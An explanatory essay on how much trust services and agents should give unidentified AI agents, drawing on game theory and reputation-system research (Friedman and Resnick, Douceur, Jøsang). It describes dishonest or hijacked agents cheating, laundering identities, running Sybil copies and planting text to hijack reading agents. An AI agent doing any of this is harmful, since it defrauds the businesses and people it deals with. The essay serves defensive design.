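# How much trust an unidentified AI agent should receive by default

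## What does it mean to trust an unidentified AI agent by default?

An AI agent is software, driven by a language model, that takes actions with some independence, such as sending requests, buying goods or running code. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose instructions it follows. When an agent approaches a website, a service or another agent, the receiver must decide how to treat it, often before learning anything specific about it. Default trust is what the receiver believes about the agent, discloses to it and permits it to do at that stage. The underlying problems of authentication, authorization, delegation and accountability have occupied parts of the standards community for decades, as Flanagan (2026) wrote in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* after a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's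 technical standards. Agents raise the same problems at greater speed and scale.

Suppose a dental practice uses an agent to buy its supplies, and usually pays $52 for a carton of gloves. The agent receives a message from a peer, meaning another agent that neither gives it instructions nor takes instructions from it. The peer names a well-known wholesaler, offers the same carton for $50, and asks for payment in advance. It provides no proof of anything.

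The buyer faces four separate questions. The first is which software is asking and who operates it. The second is whether it is acting for the wholesaler or for somebody using the wholesaler's name. The third is whether it is honest, so that the gloves will actually arrive. The fourth is what it may do or get the buyer to do, such as receive a reply, learn the delivery address or collect $50. Answering one question does little to answer the others. An attacker might have hijacked the wholesaler's real agent, and a tiny, unknown importer might be honest. The buyer can answer part of the fourth question while the first three stay open, because noting down a stranger's price doesn't commit the buyer to anything.

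In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) proposes checks that roughly follow this division. The service checks who sent the agent and what the person behind it allowed, then applies its own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation from the customer. Loosemore deliberately omits a check on the agent's honesty, because the checks should protect the service whether the agent is well-behaved or has been hijacked and exceeds its permission.

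### Unidentified, self-identified and verified agents

An unidentified agent gives no identity, or none that the receiver can check. A self-identified agent, like the glove seller, states who it is without proof, and it still counts as unidentified until somebody checks the claim. A verified agent is one whose claimed identifier the receiver has checked.

The glove seller gave a name, but it belongs in the same class as an agent that gave none, because anyone can type a name. The buyer should judge the name by who else would use it. If the wholesaler's real agents and impostors are equally likely to open with the wholesaler's name, the name doesn't change the odds that the seller is honest. If impostors use famous names more often than honest sellers do, the name lowers those odds.

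Some agents never declare themselves. Loosemore warns that an agent working inside a customer's own browser or app may look to the service exactly like the customer. This route has become common in shopping. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the fraud-prevention company's own network of merchants, reports that agents' orders between 26 and 30 November 2026 were 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. In the week of 23 November, 80% of agents' orders went through stores' ordinary pages, which the agents clicked through as a shopper would. The other 20% used a commerce protocol, which lets the store hand the agent its checkout directly. In early September, ordinary pages had accounted for only 15%. Some of the orders placed through ordinary pages may have come from identified agents, because an agent can still sign its requests there, but the 80% suggests how often agents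 now reach stores through pages built for people.

Growth figures for agent traffic need some care because they start from a very small base. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reported that the security company Cheq had recorded a hundredfold rise in agent traffic over 45 days, though agents were still a small share of traffic. Larger totals usually count something other than shopping agents. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) reported that Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of more than a fifth of the web, found in mid-2026 that over half of internet traffic was non-human. But 52% of the crawler requests Cloudflare could sort by purpose were collecting training data for AI models, which is a different activity from shopping.

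Dealings between two agents from different organisations are rarer still. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) interviewed people in online marketplaces, insurance, finance and agent start-ups. They found few systems designed to connect agents to one another, even within a single organisation. They did find that consumers' own agents were starting to use companies' customer-facing services, some of which run their own agents. So the glove offer is a little ahead of ordinary practice in 2026.

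If the practice ran both agents itself, it would know where the seller came from. A marketplace with common rules could vouch for both agents if they belonged to it. The open internet offers neither assurance, and trust between the principals there is, in their study's terms, "verified or absent".

### Authentication, authorization and reputation

Authentication means checking that a party controls the identifier it claims, such as a web domain or a cryptographic key. Authorization means deciding what a party may do. Reputation is a record or score of past conduct attached to an identifier. People often confuse the three in conversation, usually by treating successful authentication as if it also established authorization and reputation.

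Suppose the glove seller proves that it controls the wholesaler's domain. The buyer now has good reason to apply what it knows about the wholesaler, which may include years of prompt deliveries. If the seller had instead proved control of a domain registered last week, the authentication would have been just as successful, but the buyer would have learned almost nothing about whether the gloves were likely to arrive. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, makes the same point about the identity systems being built for the web, which can tell a site who a visitor is but don't settle whether the site should let the visitor in.

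Authorization is complicated because two parties make decisions. Reid and colleagues define it from the sending side, as making sure that each agent acts with a mandate from its principal. A valid mandate shows that the principal consented, but the receiver has no duty to accept and makes its own decision. For example, a wholesaler may authorize its agent to sell gloves at any price it likes, but the dental practice remains free to buy elsewhere.

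Reputation depends on authentication, because a record is useful only if the receiver can tell whose it is. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes open networks in which agents verify each other's identities and check each other's histories before starting a task together. The paper also warns against a single overall score, because conduct can vary greatly between lines of business. For example, a seller's spotless record in gloves is little evidence of how it would handle patients' files.

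### Believing, disclosing and permitting

A receiver makes at least three decisions about how much to trust an unidentified AI agent, and it can trust the agent more in one than in another.

The receiving agent decides what to believe, what to disclose, and what to permit. The buying agent might accept that gloves are on sale for $50 somewhere, doubt that the wholesaler sent the message, and suspend judgement on whether the carton is in stock. It also decides whether to disclose information such as its budget, its delivery address, its present supplier's name, and the fact that it is running low. Finally, it decides what the other agent may do to its systems and what it will do at the other agent's request, such as paying.

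Whether a receiver believes an agent is a separate question from what it lets the agent do or tells it. The operator of a public website lets every visitor read its pages without believing anything in particular about them. A hospital's agent might fully believe that a caller is a patient's relative and still disclose nothing, because the relative has no right to the information. Some mistakes are also easier to undo than others. A receiver can drop a false belief once it finds a better source, and a bank can sometimes reverse a payment, but nobody can make a dishonest seller forget a delivery address. A receiver that sets one overall level of trust will therefore tend to be too strict about some requests and too lax about others.

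### The break-even rule

In the essay *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* (1981/82), the sociologist Coleman treated placing trust as a bet. To trust someone is to put resources at that person's disposal, which leaves the truster better off if that person proves trustworthy and worse off if not.

Let p be the probability that the agent is honest, here meaning that it will keep its side of the deal. Let B be the benefit to the receiver if it is honest and L the loss if it is not. Accepting brings B with probability p and costs L with probability 1 − p, while refusing brings nothing. Accepting is the better choice on average when

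pB − (1 − p)L > 0,

which rearranges to

p > L / (L + B).

Coleman wrote an equivalent condition in terms of odds, p/(1 − p) > L/G, where G (for gain) is the same quantity as B.

For the gloves, B is $2, the saving on the usual price, and L is $50, the prepayment the buyer loses if the seller cheats. The threshold is 50/52, so the buyer should accept only if p is above about 0.96. At p = 0.95, which sounds fairly trustworthy, the buyer loses an average of 60 cents per deal. At 0.97, it gains 44 cents. If one of 26 sellers cheats, the loss cancels the savings from the 25 honest ones.

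The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to B, so a $5,000 order with a $200 saving has the same threshold as any other order with that ratio. This assumes, as Coleman states, that the receiver has no particular fear of large losses. A small practice that could not absorb a $5,000 loss would want better odds.

The rule applies separately to each thing the receiver might believe, disclose or permit, because each has its own B and L. Noting the price for later comparison requires only a low p because it risks very little, though a message can carry text meant to hijack the agent that reads it. Prepayment requires a p of 0.96. The receiver can lower the threshold by limiting what the other agent can do, which reduces L.

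In Coleman's leading example, the London merchant bank Hambros advanced a Norwegian shipowner £200,000 within minutes of his phone call on a Friday afternoon. Had the bank expected to earn £2,000, the loan would have made sense only if p, the probability of repayment, was above 0.99. But the shipowner was a prominent client, and the manager he called made it his business to gather information about Norway. The manager described the decision as an equation with one unknown, whether the loan would work out. Our buying agent has that unknown too, and it also does not know who is contacting it.

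### A default is a value of p

Coleman observed that, of the three quantities, p is often the one the decision-maker knows least about. Information is valuable largely because it moves p well above or below the threshold. A default is the value of p that a receiver uses when it has no such information about the particular agent. Even a receiver that has never considered the question has a default, and its behavior shows roughly what that default is.

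*Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises* (2009) lists three starting values for an agent with no history: 1 for the trusting, 1/2 for the neutral and 0 for the untrusting. Under the break-even rule, a receiver that starts at 1 accepts every offer with any benefit, one that starts at 0 refuses every offer with anything to lose, and one that starts at 1/2 accepts only when B is larger than L. The neutral receiver would refuse the gloves, because accepting them would lose it $24 on average. According to *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026), simple technical systems often have to start from a 50-50 guess and revise it afterwards. That guess is convenient, but it isn't based on evidence that half of all strangers are honest, so a receiver that knows how often similar offers have turned out badly should use that rate instead.

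James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, objects that Coleman's model takes p as given and never explains where it comes from. This seems right, and the gap is serious for anyone choosing a default. His other main objection is that the model offers only trust or refusal, when people can also monitor. In his own model of an employer and a worker, monitoring catches cheating and also makes the worker more likely to behave honestly.

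Suppose the buying agent can run a check that costs 50 cents and catches every dishonest seller (real checks miss some). At p = 0.9, checking first gains $1.30 on average, while paying outright loses $3.20 and refusing yields nothing. With these numbers, checking beats refusing whenever p is above 0.25 and beats paying outright whenever p is below 0.99, so between those values the buyer doesn't need a precise estimate of the seller's honesty.

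### The possible defaults

PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) reported that retailers were already making different choices in autumn 2026 about whether and how to let shopping agents in. A receiver has three broad options and can choose differently for different requests.

The receiver can refuse any agent whose identity it cannot check. Loosemore's rule, for example, requires agents that arrive through a declared channel to have the operator's digital signature. A receiver that refuses all unidentified agents acts as though p were below every threshold. In the gloves example the threshold was 0.96, so a receiver could refuse even if it thought most strangers were honest.

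A default policy can let an unidentified agent do some things and not others, or act only up to a certain amount. Walmart announced an Agent Gateway on 21 October 2026 with controls over what shopping software can buy and see, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026). Companies and developers get it first, so we can't yet infer much from it about how Walmart would treat an unidentified agent.

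Alternatively, the receiver can admit until misbehaviour, which means treating the newcomer like anyone else and no longer admitting it after a bad act. The receiver then has to decide what counts as a bad act. *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises* describes a policy called damnation, under which a single broken promise makes an agent wholly untrustworthy. It judges this policy excessive because the failure may have had causes outside the agent's control. For example, a late carton of gloves is not necessarily fraud. The receiver also has to recognise the offender when it comes back. It may fail to do so if the offender practises identity laundering, which means dropping the identity with the bad record and returning under a new registration.

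## Why not trust every newcomer until it misbehaves?

The main objection to this default is identity laundering, which older research calls whitewashing. If the glove seller takes the dental practice's $50 and sends nothing, it can register a new identifier for free the next morning. The next buyer can't tell it from an honest seller on its first day.

The more receivers trust strangers, the more a launderer gains from each new identity. *Avoiding Whitewashing in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Resource Sharing Network* (2013) models a network in which a member that never shares anything changes its identity after every round. After k rounds it has gained k times what a newcomer gains in one round, and part of that one-round gain rises with the reputation the network gives newcomers at the start.

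People were abusing the trust of online groups, and moving on to new ones when caught, long before AI agents existed. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, retell a newspaper report about a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found her out, she moved on to other groups with new stories, the last known being that she was dying of AIDS. After a similar hoax, a group for parents of premature babies agreed to let a coordinator check that its members were such parents. Many members had already stopped posting, and the suspicion put off some newcomers. The defence therefore did some harm too, and Friedman and Resnick calculated the minimum harm that such a defence must do.

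*Tempting the Agent* (2026) raises the same worry about AI agents. An agent with a good record can cheat on one valuable deal, drop its identity and easily re-enter the market under a new one, while whoever controls it suffers little. The controller can also create new identities automatically.

### A game with free name changes

Friedman and Resnick's model has M players. In each period a fraction α of them leave and the same number of new players arrive, so the average stay is 1/α periods. At α = 0.1, it is ten periods. Chance pairs the players in each period, and each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs, with the row player's first, are:

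| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does, yet two cooperators do better than two defectors. In a sale, the seller would cooperate by delivering the gloves and the buyer by paying for them. Either would defect by keeping both the gloves and the money.

Everyone can see the full history of every identifier. But before any period, a player can switch to a new identifier for free, and nobody can then tell the player from a real newcomer. Players also make mistakes with a small probability ε, defecting when they mean to cooperate or cooperating when they mean to defect. Friedman and Resnick give the example of a backgammon player whose connection drops and whose opponent takes this for bad sportsmanship.

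V, the average payoff per player per period, measures how well a society does. It is 1 if everyone always cooperates and 0 if everyone always defects.

### Punishing cheats with fixed names and with free ones

If players cannot change their names, a mild rule is enough to sustain cooperation. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in the previous period, and they defect for one period against anyone who broke it.

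A cheat gains 1 now. In the next period its partner defects, so the cheat gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. The cheat is still in the game with probability 1 − α, so its expected loss is 2(1 − α), or 1.8 at α = 0.1. This is more than the gain, so cheating leaves a player worse off, and V stays close to 1, lowered only by the mistakes. In this world, trusting every newcomer until it misbehaves is the right default.

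When names are free, a player that cheats can take a new one, and the others will cooperate with it as they would with any newcomer. The expected loss from cheating falls from 1.8 to zero, while the gain stays at 1. Every player does better by cheating and changing its name each period, so the rule no longer sustains cooperation.

If players can't single out the cheat, they could punish everybody by all cooperating until the first defection and then all defecting forever. A new name then doesn't help the cheat, because nobody will cooperate with it. As long as nobody makes a mistake, this threat supports full cooperation for any α up to 1/2.

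But a single mistake sets off the punishment. In a population of 1,000 where each player slips once in 1,000 moves, the chance of getting through one period without a slip is about 37%, and through five it is under 1%. After the first slip everyone defects permanently, so V is 0 in the long run. Limiting the punishment to a few periods would help little in a large population, because somebody slips in almost every period and the punishment would hardly ever stop. A vandal could also trigger it deliberately, and Friedman and Resnick expect that someone would do so for fun.

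### Paying dues

Players can sustain cooperation even when new names are free, if a new name is worth less than an old one with a good record. Friedman and Resnick call their version of this "paying your dues". Two newcomers cooperate with each other, and so do two veterans (players whose identifiers have a record). When a veteran in good standing meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran defects with probability q̂. If either player has broken these rules, both defect. A rule-breaker therefore does best to take a new name and start again as a newcomer.

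The veterans need to exploit newcomers just often enough to make cheating pointless. A cheat gains 1 today. With probability 1 − α it is still playing in the next period, now as a newcomer. It will probably meet a veteran (probability 1 − α in a large population), and dues then cost it 2. Otherwise it meets another newcomer, and loses the extra 1 that it could have taken as a veteran. If mistakes are negligible, the gain and the expected loss balance when

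(1 − α) × q̂ × [2(1 − α) + α] = 1,

which gives

q̂ = 1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α)).

At α = 0.1 this is 1/(0.9 × 1.9), or about 0.585, so veterans exploit newcomers in about 58% of their meetings and cooperate in the rest.

The cost to society is smaller than that figure might suggest, because such meetings are fairly rare. In any period, 90% of players are veterans and 10% of those veterans meet a newcomer, so about 5.3% of all players defect (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.585). Each defection lowers the pair's combined payoff from 2 to 1. V is therefore about 1 − 0.053, or 0.947. The general formula is

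V = 1 − α/(2 − α).

A player earns −0.05 on average in its first period, instead of 1. Over the nine further periods it can expect to play, it recovers about 0.53 by exploiting later newcomers. Its net loss is also about 0.53, out of the 10 it could have earned if names were fixed.

In practice, newcomers' dues are usually milder than being cheated outright. Friedman and Resnick cite online trading of cards for the game Magic, where the trader without a reputation sends his card first and risks getting nothing back. On eBay, a seller might wait for a newcomer's payment to clear before shipping the goods, but ship to an established buyer at once. For the glove seller, dues could mean shipping the carton first and collecting the $50 after it arrives, which an honest wholesaler can accept but which leaves a seller with no gloves no way to make money.

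### Why no other arrangement does much better

Friedman and Resnick proved that no rule can avoid much of the 5% loss. Their theorem concerns equilibria, which are sets of strategies that no player can improve on by changing its own strategy alone. For any α below 0.3 and any value V above 1 − α/(2 − α), no equilibrium reaches V if mistakes are rare enough and the population is large enough that they still happen regularly. Friedman and Resnick call this limit the stable value. It is 1 with fixed names and, at α = 0.1, about 0.947 with free names.

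The proof starts from the fact that veterans must, on average, earn enough more than newcomers to deter players from cheating and returning as newcomers. Letting veterans exploit newcomers creates this gap with the smallest total loss, because veterans gain part of what newcomers lose.

In a large population, treating newcomers worse after someone cheats wouldn't deter cheating. Suppose veterans demanded dues from newcomers only after a period in which somebody misbehaved. Mistakes already produce many defections, so one player's cheating would barely change the total or affect whether newcomers owed dues. And because some mistake happens in nearly every period, newcomers would owe dues nearly always.

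The same reasoning counts against slow starts, in which newcomers deal only for low stakes until they have a record. Friedman and Resnick found these less efficient than dues. Under dues, a veteran exploits a newcomer, who loses 2 while the veteran gains 1, so the pair loses 1. If the two skip the deal instead, each loses 1, so the pair loses 2 and the newcomer suffers only half the penalty. Dealing for low stakes amounts to partly skipping the deal.

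This ranking is about deterrence, though, and assumes that nearly all players respond to incentives. A low limit also caps what a receiver can lose to a newcomer that will cheat regardless of the consequences. That benefit counts for little in the model, which includes only a tiny fraction of malicious players. A receiver that expects many of them has a stronger reason to start with a low limit than the theorem implies.

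### Entry fees and once-in-a-lifetime identifiers

The theorem applies when new names are free. The most direct remedy is to charge for them. A cheat then pays again each time it returns under a new name, while veterans can treat honest newcomers well. A fee only transfers money, so in principle nothing is wasted.

An entry fee is hard to set because money matters more to some players than to others. In Friedman and Resnick's example, α is 0.1 and a given fee hurts a poor player 100 times as much as a rich one. To deter a rich cheat, the fee F must satisfy 0.9 × 0.01 × F ≥ 1, so it must be at least 111. But a poor player won't pay more than 10, the most it can expect to gain from its entire time in the game. A fee of 10 would keep poor players in, but it would cost a rich cheat only 0.1 for each new name, while each fraud would gain it 1. Friedman and Resnick conclude that the best fee will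 often exclude some players and still fail to deter the wealthiest.

Paying the fees back to the participants doesn't solve this. It gives people a reason to stay after they have lost interest, and those who expect to leave early never recover what they paid. Another possibility is to require deposits that cheaters forfeit, but then a central authority has to decide who cheated.

A system can also require someone to put reputation at risk before a newcomer joins. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) rejects entry fees because they exclude researchers with few resources. Instead, an existing member can vouch for a newcomer by locking up some of her own reputation for a set period. She loses it if the newcomer is punished during that time for collusion or for running fake identities. Each member can vouch for only a limited number of newcomers a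 year. This deters false identities without charging honest newcomers, but it favors people who already know a member, so the design also accepts an institution's endorsement, proof of personhood or independent recognition.

Friedman and Resnick prefer a different solution, which they call once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. A trusted intermediary gives each person at most one such identifier for each arena, or field of activity, such as one site's auctions. People can still use ordinary identifiers, but they have no reason to, because everyone defects against anyone who does. This effectively fixes each person's name within an arena, so the mild one-period punishment works again and the stable value returns to 1 for both rich and poor.

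The identifier needn't reveal who the person is. Friedman and Resnick explain the cryptographic method, called a blind signature, using an envelope and carbon paper. The applicant writes a new identifier on a letter, seals it in the envelope with the carbon paper and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she hasn't applied before and signs the envelope. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, which she takes out and uses as a certificate. The intermediary knows that she has an identifier but not which one.

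Some weaknesses remain. The intermediary might guess who holds a new identifier from when it first appears, unless people wait a random time before using theirs. A determined cheat could borrow other people's real identities to obtain several certificates. Someone also has to decide how many activities an arena should cover. A wider arena applies a cheat's bad record to more activities, but it also links activities that an honest person may want to keep apart, such as selling sex toys and selling children's toys.

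### How well AI agents fit the model

The assumption that names are free fits many AI agents well. *AgentValve* (2026) describes registries built to ERC-8004, a proposed standard for listing AI agents on a blockchain. These registries have been running on Ethereum since January 2026, and an agent can join without permission. The assumption that participants make mistakes also fits, since agents misread instructions and attackers hijack them.

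However, mistakes in the model are independent of one another, while copied agents may make correlated mistakes. A malicious message that fools one agent can probably fool every copy of it on the same day. Receivers would then see a thousand defections at once and might reasonably take them for an attack.

The model also assumes a complete and truthful public record. The registries fall far short of this because agents submit feedback about one another. *AgentValve* cites measurements in which a single top rating moved the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90 on every blockchain studied. A launderer in such a registry may need only one friendly review to look established.

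Copying most undermines the assumption that each player has one identifier at a time and meets partners at random. An operator can run a thousand copies of an agent and have them trade with each other. When one of its veteran agents exploits one of its newcomers, the operator keeps what the newcomer gives up, so the newcomer becomes a veteran with almost no loss to the operator. Identity laundering then becomes a Sybil attack, in which one party operates many identities that pass as independent.

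People have built up false reputations on a small scale without AI. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) describes how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making some honest sales first. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

Dues are also harder to set when the stakes vary. In the model, a cheat always gains exactly 1, so dues can be set to match. In a real market, dues large enough to deter a seller from stealing $50 may not deter it from stealing $5,000. A seller can pay its dues on cartons of gloves, then cheat on a larger order.

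Many AI agents also exist for a single task, which makes α high. The formula for q̂ reaches 1 when α is about 0.38, which means an average stay of about 2.6 periods. At higher values of α, veterans could exploit every newcomer they met and still not deter cheating. A principal could lengthen the stay by using one lasting identifier for all its short-lived agents. The model's players don't know when they will leave, but a principal may know when it will retire its identifier, and it would then have no reason to protect the identifier's reputation just before that date.

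Most of these differences make laundering easier for AI agents than for the players in the model, so the figure of 0.947 is probably optimistic for an open market of agents. The reasoning behind the figure still holds. If a new name is free and receivers treat it as well as an old one with a good record, the threat of a bad record deters nobody.

### What score should a newcomer start with?

Most reputation systems for software agents don't tell veterans to exploit newcomers. They give each agent a score, which other agents use to decide how to treat it, so the penalty for being new depends on the starting score. Jøsang and Ismail's beta reputation system, named after the probability distribution behind it, calculates

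score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2),

where "good" and "bad" are the numbers of good and bad dealings. The score is an estimate of the probability that the next dealing will be good. An agent with no history starts at 1/2, the neutral value.

Suppose an agent has 2 good dealings and 6 bad ones, which gives it a score of 0.3. If it drops its identity and returns as a stranger, its score rises to 0.5. Jøsang and Ismail acknowledge that a dishonest participant can start fresh this way whenever its reputation turns bad.

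Laundering helps the seller more than the step from 0.3 to 0.5 suggests. The dental practice's threshold for prepaying is about 0.96, so it would refuse this seller under either name. But the new identity needs only 24 good dealings in a row to reach that level, 148 fewer than the 172 the old one needs.

A lower starting score reduces the gain. Let s be the starting score and keep the rest of the formula the same:

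score = (good + 2s) / (good + bad + 2).

This score is a weighted average of the starting score s and the agent's share of good dealings. If that share is below s, the score is too, and the agent gains by returning under a new identity. The agent in the example has a share of 2/8, so s must be 0.25 or less for it to gain nothing by returning. At s = 0.25, its old and new identities both score 0.25.

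An agent that has cheated every time has a score of zero, so only a starting score of zero removes the gain from starting over under a new identity for every possible record. *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) reviews SPORAS, an early reputation system that follows this logic. Newcomers start at the minimum score, so nobody's score can fall below theirs. But honest newcomers then have the same score as the worst cheats, and Huynh and colleagues note that this may discourage them from joining. If receivers refused to deal with any agent that had a score of zero, a newcomer could never earn its first good mark.

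*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* proposes making a new identity worth less than a damaged one, so that an offender does better to repair its reputation than to start again under a new name. During a probation period, a newcomer can stake only a limited amount of reputation and can't vouch for anyone else.

A system can also make a reputation easier to repair by giving older feedback less weight. Jøsang and Ismail do this with a forgetting factor, so the agent with 6 bad dealings would need far fewer than 172 good ones to recover. The drawback is that a cheat can offset an old fraud with a run of small honest sales. But forgetting does help against agents that build a good name to exploit it. Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004) simulated such traitors in *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*. In a network with long memories, cooperation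 lasted until one player turned traitor after 600 rounds, profited from its old reputation, and was copied by the others. Cooperation stayed high when players relied on recent history instead.

### Adjusting to how recent strangers behaved

Any fixed starting score is a guess about strangers in general, and the right score depends on who is arriving. Feldman and colleagues argue that a fixed policy will help strangers too little when most are honest newcomers and too much when most have taken new identities to escape bad records. Their alternative, "Stranger Adaptive", sets the probability of helping a stranger equal to the services that recent strangers have provided divided by the services they have consumed.

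Each player stores only this ratio, r, and treats it as if it came from a fixed number of recent services (10 in the simulations). If r is 1, the player acts as though strangers had provided 5 services and consumed 5. When another stranger consumes a service, r falls to 5/6, or about 0.83. After five such strangers in a row, r is about 0.45, so the player helps fewer than half of the strangers who ask. When strangers provide services, r rises again. The player doesn't have to work out which strangers are launderers.

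Feldman and colleagues tested the policy of trusting every newcomer on simulated players that could switch to any strategy that seemed to earn more. By default, a third started out always cooperating, a third always defecting, and a third reciprocating according to how much others had given and taken. The defectors changed identity after every transaction. When reciprocators always helped strangers, cooperation failed completely.

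Never helping strangers worked when players shared a common history, because launderers always looked like strangers and so got no help. It failed when players knew only their own past dealings, because reciprocators refused one another at the first meeting and never began to cooperate. The adaptive policy did well in both settings. With shared history, it did as well as never helping strangers as long as fewer than about 10% of players left each round.

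This result is in some tension with Friedman and Resnick's theorem. An adaptive receiver becomes generous when strangers behave well, and that generosity makes laundering worthwhile again. One launderer among many barely changes the ratio, so the ratio does little to deter it. The policy is probably better at limiting the damage from a wave of launderers than at removing the temptation to launder.

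It also penalizes honest newcomers for what other strangers did. An attacker with many copies of an agent could send a burst of badly behaved strangers so that receivers shut out the attacker's new competitors. The attacker could also send well-behaved strangers first and cheat once the ratio had risen.

### References that the newcomer carries

A newcomer to one receiver may have a long history elsewhere. Huynh and colleagues' trust model, FIRE, lets an agent bring that history with it. After each deal, the agent asks its partner for a signed rating, which it stores and shows to new partners, much as a job applicant shows references. The receiver can check the signatures, so the agent can't alter what its partners wrote. FIRE also gives recent ratings more weight than old ones.

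Huynh and colleagues compared references with direct experience in a simulated market of 100 service providers and 500 consumers. Consumers who relied on their own experience needed more than 100 interactions to reach a reasonable level of benefit, while those who used references had passed that level after five. References are also consistent with requiring dues from newcomers, because an agent that changes its identity to escape a bad record loses its good references too.

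However, an agent chooses which references to show, and a sensible one shows only its best. Huynh and colleagues accept that references therefore tend to overstate how well an agent will perform. If the glove seller shows ten excellent references, the buyer can't tell whether it made ten sales or a hundred.

The simulation also assumed that all agents report honestly, which Huynh and colleagues call unrealistic for an open system. A later thesis on FIRE, *Trust and reputation in open multi-agent systems*, added a way to judge raters' credibility. This matters for AI agents because a seller could have its own copies sign its references, and the praise would be worthless even though the signatures were genuine. A truly new agent has no references, so the receiver still needs a default level of trust for it.

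### Judging strangers by visible traits

When an agent has no record and no references, a receiver can still consider what kind of agent it is. FIRE does this with rules that the receiver's owner writes in advance. Under one example rule, a buyer expects ordinary sellers to deliver slightly lower quality than they promised, and gives this expectation little weight. Under another, an agent expects complete honesty from its teammates.

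In *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems* (Burnett, Norman and Sycara, 2013), agents learn such rules themselves. An agent compares the features of its past partners with how those partners behaved, and applies the resulting stereotypes to partners it has never met. Agents can also share their stereotypes, which helps those with little experience.

Suppose a buyer starts with even odds that a seller is honest, and has found that 90% of honest sellers and 30% of dishonest ones use a web domain more than a year old. An old domain then raises the probability of honesty from 0.5 to 0.75, which is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3). That is useful but still far below the 0.96 needed for prepayment. A trait is good evidence only if it is harder for dishonest agents to acquire than for honest ones. If dishonest sellers learn what buyers look for and 90% of the dishonest sellers acquire old domains,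 the probability goes back to 0.5.

Stereotypes can also be unfair to honest agents that resemble dishonest ones. They can spread when one agent passes on a prejudice as though it were experience, and others may then refuse sellers they know nothing about. Burnett and colleagues show that an agent can use stereotypes to detect unwanted bias in the opinions it receives. An agent may find its own bias harder to correct, because if it refuses every seller of a certain kind, it never learns which ones would have delivered.

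## What can one party gain by registering many agents?

A launderer uses new identities one after another, while a Sybil attacker runs many at once. The name "Sybil" comes from a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities.

Suppose the dental practice's buying agent is unsure about the glove seller and asks three other agents whether the seller delivers. If each would wrongly vouch for a cheat one time in ten, independently of the others, a cheat gets three good references once in a thousand tries. A cheat that runs all three agents gets three good references every time.

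An attacker can also use many agents to multiply any allowance given to each newcomer. A marketplace that gives every new agent $50 of credit can lose $50,000 to one party with 1,000 agents. The attacker can also make an unusual price look normal. If ten sellers quote $60 for a carton of gloves, $55 looks like a bargain, but the buyer usually pays $52, and one party may have sent all ten quotes.

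### Why tests can't tell one party from many

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) argues that a receiver has no practical way to make agents prove they are separate from one another unless a central authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different party. The paper is about peer-to-peer networks, which often store copies of a file with several members in case one loses or corrupts it. If those members are really one machine under several names, the extra copies give no protection.

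Without an authority, a receiver can either test identities itself or let identities it has already accepted vouch for others. Douceur's model favors the receiver by assuming that every message arrives, nobody can forge a cryptographic key, and attackers can't flood the network. Even under these assumptions, neither method reliably stops one party from posing as many.

Two identities can directly prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one party could not do alone. For example, the receiver can ask each identity to solve a different puzzle by finding an input that makes a hash function (a formula that scrambles data unpredictably) produce a number ending in many zeros. The only way to solve it is to guess repeatedly, but the receiver can check an answer immediately. The receiver could also ask each identity to store a large amount of random data or to reply within a short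 time.

These tests must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass, so an attacker with 500 times that participant's resources can pass as 500 participants. Such a gap is easy to create because anyone can rent computing power by the hour.

The problem is worse when the receiver doesn't test everyone at once, because the attacker can solve a puzzle for one identity and then use the same machine for the next, without limit. An open marketplace can't test everyone at once because agents arrive all day. Storage is a partial exception, since the receiver can keep asking for random excerpts of the data, which stops the attacker from reusing the space. But honest participants then have to give up most of their storage too.

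Testing an AI agent's abilities has the same problem. If an agent correctly answers a question that only a capable language model can answer, it is using a capable model, but the same model can answer for a thousand registered agents.

Vouching doesn't solve the problem either. If a receiver accepts any newcomer that q accepted identities vouch for, an attacker who holds q accepted identities can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. Douceur shows that even an attacker with a single weak machine can gain extra identities if honest participants run their tests at different times. The attacker divides the participants into groups of q and passes each group's tests under a different name, which that group then vouches for. With 1,000 honest participants and q = 10, the attacker ends up with 100 identities. A system that can tolerate a third of its identities being hostile can then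 tolerate only one hostile party in 300.

For the tests to work, all participants would need nearly equal resources, and they would all have to test every identity at the same time. Each identity would also need more vouchers than there are hostile parties in the whole system. Douceur concludes that no large system can meet these conditions.

The authority can be a company that issues certificates, but it can also be the organisation that allocates internet addresses. Douceur gives the example of a storage network that derived each machine's identity partly from its internet address, and so relied on this organisation. Such a dependence is easy to overlook. A proposed privacy feature for internet addresses would have weakened the network's defence, although it had nothing to do with storage.

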